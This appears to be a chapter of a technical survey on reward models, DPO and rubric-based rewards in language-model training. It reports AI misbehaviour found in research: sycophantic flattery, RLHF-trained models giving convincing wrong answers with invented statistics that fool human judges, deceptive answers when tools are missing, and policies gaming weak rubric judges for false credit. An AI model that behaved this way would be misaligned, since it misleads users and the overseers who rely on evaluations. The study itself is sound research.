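Going back to the late March version did not completely solve the problem, because that model was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to be willing to block a launch over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

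OpenAI addressed the problem more fully in its next model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a test of prompts likely to provoke flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If similar graders supplied both the reward and the test scores, the figures may slightly overstate the improvement, but it is still large.

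### Goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most of this to a training reward meant to encourage the style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for enthusiasm about knowledge and playful language. But the reward also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

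OpenAI discovered the habit by chance. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very worried until GPT-5.4, when the rise was bigger and OpenAI looked at where the mentions were coming from. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times higher than in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

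OpenAI then compared answers written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with either word higher. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around half.

OpenAI doesn't explain in detail how it computed this reward. A reward model trained on comparisons might have learned to favour goblins because labellers enjoyed them. A language model judging answers against a description of the personality might have treated a goblin as a sign of playfulness. The case is therefore good evidence that rewards can favour things their designers didn't intend, but not about learned reward models in particular.

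The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model used the word more readily, and reusing its answers could reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It notes that reused answers can also end up in preference data, where they could lead a later reward model to score such answers more highly.

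Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used small open models to study when a habit spreads like this. They fine-tuned a model to put the word "goblin" in every answer under one system prompt, then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. They fine-tuned 120 models in all, covering 15 training prompts, two base models and four behaviours. The goblin habit spread widely when it was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

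To explain the difference, researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's hidden states from their usual values before any fine-tuning. The learned behaviour tended to be more closely tied to prompts that moved them further, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

This suggests that mentions of goblins should have stayed mostly within a distinctive personality such as Nerdy, unless something else helped them spread. Zhao and colleagues found that habits a model learned under a special prompt spread further if it had first been fine-tuned without one, even on an unrelated behaviour. Reused training data may have had a similar effect at OpenAI, though their experiments used far smaller models, which learned to mention goblins by imitation, without a reward.

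OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

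### Wrong answers that convinced people

In the cases so far, people could see that something was wrong once they looked at enough answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a fault that people may not see at all. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they asked whether RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing without making answers correct more often. (This is not the Wen whose team trained reward models on flipped labels.)

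The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against either of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of about 34 tests each. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

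The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

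| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved of them more. In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

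The answers had become harder to judge, and the judges were not being careless. Readers used their full three minutes with both the untrained and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The untrained model often argued for one option and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and used plausible invented statistics or selected quotations as support. Its programs were more tangled, so judges relied on running tests instead of reading the code. For one problem, the trained model's faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

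When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the set-up made this outcome almost inevitable. They found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

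They then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. With the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It didn't fall in this run, so the missing passage can't be the whole reason for the earlier fall.

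Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Much human feedback is given under those conditions, but that doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy, which can then earn little extra reward by trying to answer correctly.

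The critique doesn't overturn the measurements of human judgement, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. But it makes the reading results poor evidence about RLHF as developers normally practise it. They are better evidence of what happens when a reward can't distinguish true answers from plausible ones. The critique weakens the programming results less. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

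Two related studies found that training a model on people's immediate reactions can both please and mislead them. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a test about shopping advice, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. In a 200-person study of shopping advice reported in *RLHS* (2025), people advised by a model trained on immediate feedback were satisfied at first, but their satisfaction later dropped significantly.

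### Would a better reward model have helped?

A more accurate reward model would have made the reversed-sign incident worse, because it would have trained the policy more precisely towards what people hate. Developers can guard against this kind of error by putting a few obviously good and bad answers through the whole training program before a run and checking that the good ones receive higher rewards.

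A more accurate reward model wouldn't have prevented the flattery in the GPT-4o update either. Users in the A/B test preferred the flattering model, so a reward that predicted their reactions perfectly would still have encouraged flattery. OpenAI later fixed this by adding a reward for something it had decided it wanted, regardless of how users reacted. This made the reward better without fitting it more closely to user feedback.

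A better reward model might have trouble preventing even the goblins, though they look most like a fault it would prevent because no one had asked for them. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, so a labeller comparing two answers could sensibly prefer the one that has it. The word becomes annoying when it turns up across many conversations, and a reward that scores one answer at a time can't measure that. Training can turn a slight preference into a near-universal habit, as with the bullet points in an earlier example. Developers can catch this by counting words and other features across thousands of answers, which is how OpenAI eventually identified the goblins.

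Persuasive wrong answers are rewarded because of faults in the judgements. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted a reader's three-minute verdict would reward a convincing fabrication. Ziegler and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they trained GPT-2 models to summarise. After 60,000 labels, the models summarised news articles almost entirely by copying sentences from them. Labellers preferred these to human-written summaries 84% of the time. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers found 29 of the 30 summaries they checked accurate, but they had wanted a different kind of summary.

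One suggestion is to ask labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real. Giving the judge more information also helps, as the rerun with full passages showed.

Developers can also build tasks where they know in advance that a confident answer must be false. For GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or removed essential material from requests, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. On a test that asked about images but left them out, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older o3. The models differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole improvement. It is also hard to see how developers could build such a task for the flatmate question, because nobody knows beforehand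 which advice will turn out to be bad.

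## Can training skip the reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on labellers' comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Because it aims at the same objective as RLHF, it is the most serious challenge to the idea that a reward model is necessary. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an Interconnects essay from early 2024, predicted that most of the field would accept that year that "we may not need RL for RLHF".

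### Turning the formula round

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, which an earlier section derived. With the prompt left out, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

This gives the best policy for a known score. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, used it in reverse, to find the score for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

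Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z, which cancels. Putting the difference into the usual comparison loss, with π for the policy in training, y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c) ) − β log( π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r) ) )

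To compute this, a developer only needs the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to each of the two answers. The policy doesn't generate any text during training.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a labeller compares two replies to the flatmate question. At first the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Later in training, the policy might be 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write the calm opening and half as likely to write the generic tips. The scores are then 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.30 and 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.07. The difference of 0.37 gives a prediction that 59% of labellers will prefer the calm opening. The loss is 0.53 if the labeller did prefer it and 0.89 if not.

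Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Both probabilities can still fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. As when training a reward model, the update is larger when the model was worse at predicting which answer was preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

If 71% of labellers prefer the calm opening, the loss is lowest when its score is 0.9 higher than the score for the tips. At that point, training has multiplied the odds of the calm opening over the tips by e^9, or about 8,100. Reinforcement learning against an accurate reward model would reach the same odds with the same β.

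### A score inside the policy

DPO still learns a score, which researchers call the implicit reward. It is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an answer. In "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any scores that fit the Bradley-Terry model can take this form, apart from a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the result.

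DPO therefore rests on the same assumptions about preferences as a reward model. If labellers favour long or flattering answers, DPO learns to favour them too, and it is no better than a reward model at serving two groups who want different things. It does remove the need for a separate network and a difficult stage of training.

The first results suggested that skipping the reward model did not make the output worse. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. But PPO may not have performed as well as it could in these experiments. In a separate test on film reviews, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. That could not have happened if PPO had come close to the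 best policy.

Later comparisons mostly favour PPO, but by small margins. Ivison and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.7 points. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 compared answers from models trained on HH-RLHF, and PPO won 42, lost 30 and tied 28. If those are counts out of 100, a lead of 12 could be due to chance. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in post-training, but one such result is weak evidence for that claim.

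### Why would a detour help?

It is odd that PPO has any advantage. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same scores and training finds the exact optimum each time. A separate reward model even looks like a handicap. The comparisons hold all the information about what people want, and fitting a reward model to them can only lose some of it. Sampling new answers adds none, because the same reward model labels them.

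Yet when they tested this, training a reward model first gave better results. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss on both routes, so that the choice of algorithm couldn't affect the result. On the direct route, the policy learned from the human comparisons. On the indirect route, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on pairs of the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already been through DPO on the same data.

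Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging an answer is often simpler to learn than writing one. In their example of a maze, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. On this account, a reward model learns the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that follows from it. DPO has to find the behaviour directly, among many more possibilities.

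They also tested other explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of posts on the indirect route barely helped, so the gain doesn't seem to come from more training pairs. Varied data wasn't necessary either, since the reward model could still improve a DPO policy when a single model generated every summary in the comparisons.

Three results support their own explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The other two results came from tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. The indirect route's advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long, and it disappeared when ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, defined which summary was better.

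Those last two results may have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the comparisons may have covered the useful ones well enough for DPO to need no help. ROUGE-L depends on a reference summary that the reward model isn't given, so the model could hardly learn to predict the score, and a poor reward model wouldn't help under any theory. The explanation also implies that the gap should close with enough comparisons, but the dataset was apparently too small to show this.

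### Words and meanings

Implicit rewards tend to judge answers less accurately than separate reward models do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same loss and UltraFeedback comparisons. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
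|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

They trace the first two gaps to how each model computes its score. A separate reward model scores the hidden state for the whole answer, which largely reflects the answer's meaning. An implicit reward is a sum over the answer's tokens. Making "wait until you're both relaxed" more likely does not necessarily make "pick a quiet evening" more likely, and may even make it less likely, because the two phrases share the probability available for the next words.

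In a small experiment, separate reward models and implicit ones learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement to replies that disagreed, from four hand-written examples of each. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so Razin and colleagues reject the need to write them as an explanation for its lower accuracy. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large that probability is. With β = 0.1, a correct answer can score 0.9 above a wrong one if its probability grows 8,100 times while the wrong one's stays the same. If it began at one in a trillion, the policy will still almost never write it. They confirmed this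 with a puzzle about finding a closed route through every point of a network. An implicit reward model could tell valid routes from invalid ones 99% of the time but produced no valid routes itself.

This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues. As Razin and colleagues point out, the difficulty of writing could still explain why policies trained with DPO do worse, even if it doesn't explain why their implicit rewards are less accurate. Separate reward models are also not always better judges. In the last row of the table, which covers subjects far from the training data, the implicit reward was ahead by ten points, and the paper doesn't establish why.

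### When neither model can represent the truth

The proof that both routes lead to the same policy assumes the networks are flexible enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when they aren't. The table gives their results for unlimited data and perfect training, measured by the true score minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true score | Reward model cannot |
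|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy is too limited but the reward model isn't, RLHF learns the correct score and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. Training DPO on fresh answers doesn't necessarily remove this difference. If the reward model is too limited but the policy isn't, the reward model's errors pass into the policy. DPO avoids those errors by training directly on the comparisons.

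Real developers could be in any of these cells. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion, so the reward model may well have been weaker. But the policy's task is harder, because it has to choose each token according to how good the answers that could follow are likely to be, while a reward model only has to give a finished answer one score.

DPO's harder learning problem also takes more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which an answer has d features but only k of them affect how much its first token adds to the score. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The proof covers only two-token answers and a reward model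 trained to look specifically for a few important features. Ordinary reward model training doesn't do that explicitly, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, and treated another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and DPO did better when they limited the reward model by freezing all of it except the last block and the scoring layer. In a separate test on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce. These results agree with the theory, but because the researchers imposed the limits themselves, they are weak evidence of which limits matter in a large chatbot.

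### Fresh answers

A separate reward model can also score answers that didn't exist when people made their comparisons. Standard DPO is "offline", meaning it trains on a fixed set of answers. As the policy changes, those answers become less like the ones it writes.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the latest version of the policy supplied new answers. They also tried GRPO, a relative of PPO. A program checked the maths answers. For ordinary chat requests, the public reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4 judged the two chat benchmarks in the table.

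| Training | New answers | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Moving from old answers to fresh ones made a much bigger difference on the chat benchmarks than moving from DPO to GRPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO beat online DPO on Arena-Hard, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. On maths, updating the model that generates the answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, so the answers needn't be perfectly fresh. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning is necessary.

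However, every chat result in the table relied on a reward model, including those for DPO, so these results aren't evidence that training can skip it. New answers need to be labelled during training, and a reward model can do that fast enough, while people can't. The reward model also had its usual faults. Answers tended to get longer in online training, which the researchers attributed to Athene's bias towards length, and they had to correct for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

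Athene was trained on data from outside these experiments, and that data may have added information that DPO alone would lack. Swamy and colleagues' experiment better isolates the effect of using a reward model, because both of their methods used the same comparisons.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate proxy reward to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. They used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

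As the policy moved further from the reference policy, quality rose and then fell, much as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the new curves well, but a simple quadratic in the same distance fitted them about equally well. With small values of β, which let the policy move further, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The decline was worst for the smallest model. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries, so it was not a useful warning of the decline.

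The cause is partly different from the one in RLHF. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write the calm opening and the generic tips, and labellers are evenly split between them. The loss is then lowest when the trained policy also gives the two equal probability. It could write each half the time, or it could write each 0.5% of the time and recommend piling the plates on the flatmate's bed in the other 99% of its answers. If no comparison includes the plates answer, the DPO loss is the same for both policies.

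In reinforcement learning, the policy would write the answer about the plates during training, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would apply to it. That score might be wrong, as the section on overoptimisation described. In a toy experiment with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three direct methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data, while both answers in the comparison became less likely.

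The loss has a second weakness when labellers are unanimous, or when only one labeller has seen each pair. It keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This can also happen with a reward model, but β still limits how far the policy moves when it is trained later. In DPO, widening the gap means changing the policy itself. IPO replaces the loss with one that aims for a fixed gap, and it was less prone to overoptimisation, with little or none in the largest model.

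### What open recipes do

Many open recipes use DPO followed by reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three stages typical of modern post-training. The Olmo models, whose data and training methods are public, follow this order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 32-billion-parameter version needed no reward model in that last stage after its developers switched to GRPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps a preference-tuning stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which tested the published checkpoints on risky choices, lists that stage as DPO for both the ordinary and the reasoning models.

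Other teams have kept the reward model. Rufus-Air's developers chose one over DPO for their final stage, and Nemotron-Cascade's developers used one straight after supervised fine-tuning. Both groups of teams use programs to supply much of the reward for maths and code, so the choice between DPO and a reward model mainly affects open-ended requests. A team may also choose DPO because it is cheaper and easier to run, even if the team expects slightly worse answers.

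## Can written criteria and a language-model judge replace it?

DPO drops the separate reward model but still learns a score from comparisons. Another option is to list what a good answer should contain and have a language model, called the judge, check each item. The list is called a rubric, or a checklist if every item is a yes-or-no question. Rufus-Air's developers did something similar for instructions that no program could check. If this also works for open-ended requests, perhaps people can define helpfulness in writing by listing criteria for each prompt.

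### From a constitution to a list for each prompt

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to education, where they turn a marker's overall impression into criteria that other markers can apply. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early use of rubrics in training language models. A model judged answers against a fixed set of written principles, and its judgements served as training feedback. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment (2024) with Constitutional AI because both apply one set of principles to every prompt.

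A general principle such as "be helpful" applies equally to a question about a flatmate and one about chest pain, so the judge has to work out what help means in each case. Generative reward models write out some of this reasoning in a critique, but developers often train them on preference data, as they do ordinary reward models. A prompt-specific rubric gives the judge more guidance by listing what matters for one request, usually before the judge reads any answers.

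### A rubric for the flatmate question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write each rubric from the question and a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential points, important points, optional extras and pitfalls. The judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share:

reward = Σ w_k · s_k / Σ w_k

w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 if not. The table applies an invented rubric to the three flatmate replies from the first section and one new reply.

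| Criterion | Weight | Calm opening | Generic tips | Dirty plates | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a sentence to open the conversation | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a quiet moment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposes an arrangement for the future | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids insults and retaliation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

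The new reply reads: "Pick a quiet evening, perhaps the one before your flatmate's exam. Say, 'Can we talk about the washing-up? I've written down every plate you've left since March.' Then suggest washing up on alternate days."

This reply meets every criterion but would probably start the fight the user wants to avoid. The rubric's author could add an item against listing past offences, but another reply could fail in a way the rubric doesn't mention. The earlier theorem about incomplete proxies applies to rubrics too.

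### What checklists improved

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches directly. For each of 130,000 requests from real users, small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item exactly, they also averaged in the program's result. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

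For comparison, they used two reward models to choose the better answer, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. IFEval and InFoBench test explicit requirements. The other two benchmarks use general requests, and their figures come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used the same set-up.

| What chose the better answer | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
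|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only method that didn't lower any of these scores. Its gain on IFEval is tiny under strict grading but 2.3 points under looser grading. The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same judge. Without a checklist, that judge's choices made the policy worse on all four tests, so the checklist itself was useful.

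The paper's title is too broad, however. On general requests, the Skywork reward model did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and clearly better on AlpacaEval. Those requests are closer to the flatmate question, where the case for a learned score is strongest.

### Errors near the top

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's errors matter most among the answers it scores highly. The formula for the best policy shows why. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, with true scores of 2, 1 and −1, and β is 0.5. The best policy writes the middle answer 12% of the time and the worst one 0.2% of the time. If the reward overrates the worst answer by 1, that answer's share rises only to 1.6%. If the reward overrates the middle answer by 1 instead, the middle answer's share rises to 50%.

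A rubric for training therefore needs criteria that separate very good answers from good ones. In the flatmate example, the criterion about insults rules out the suggestion about the dirty plates, which the policy would rarely make anyway, but it doesn't help choose between two polite replies.

*Chasing the Tail* has a language model write a rubric for each prompt from examples of strong answers, which can come from models other than the policy. Its authors expect these rubrics to work on unfamiliar answers because they are designed to ignore irrelevant features. For example, a rubric that doesn't mention bullet points gives no credit for them, although a judge applying it might still favour answers that use them.

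### Who writes the rubric?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *RubricBench* that people write much better rubrics than language models do. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that could easily mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without seeing the answers, experts wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six yes-or-no items. The table shows how often judges chose the answer people preferred.

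| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges tested in this way scored 22 to 28 points higher with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The gap was nearly as large for the strongest models as for the weakest. It may be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose these pairs for their difficulty. Newer models may also write better rubrics.

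Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75% with two human-written items per prompt and 85% with eight. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the items each method generated matched none of the experts' criteria.

In one example, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks.

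Even with human-written rubrics, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 85%. Judges sometimes marked an answer as failing a necessary item and chose it anyway. In a case about hydration advice, both answers met every item, so the judge picked one for reflecting healthier habits, which the rubric didn't mention.

### How policies exploit a rubric

A static test can't show how a judge's mistakes affect a policy trained on its scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using the same rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results. On medical answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the stronger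 one on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and measured what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

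With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was therefore false credit. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. With the weak judge, false credit on medical questions also rose for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

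The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only one. In the second, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. In the third, the judge accepted something merely on the same topic. In the flatmate example, it might credit "a quiet moment" to a reply that only says to stay calm. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

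Using a stronger judge didn't fully solve the problem. Judges with the rubrics still preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Rubrics can also penalise content, but every criterion in their data had a positive weight. Adding claims could therefore raise an answer's score, while a false or irrelevant claim didn't lower it unless it broke a listed criterion.

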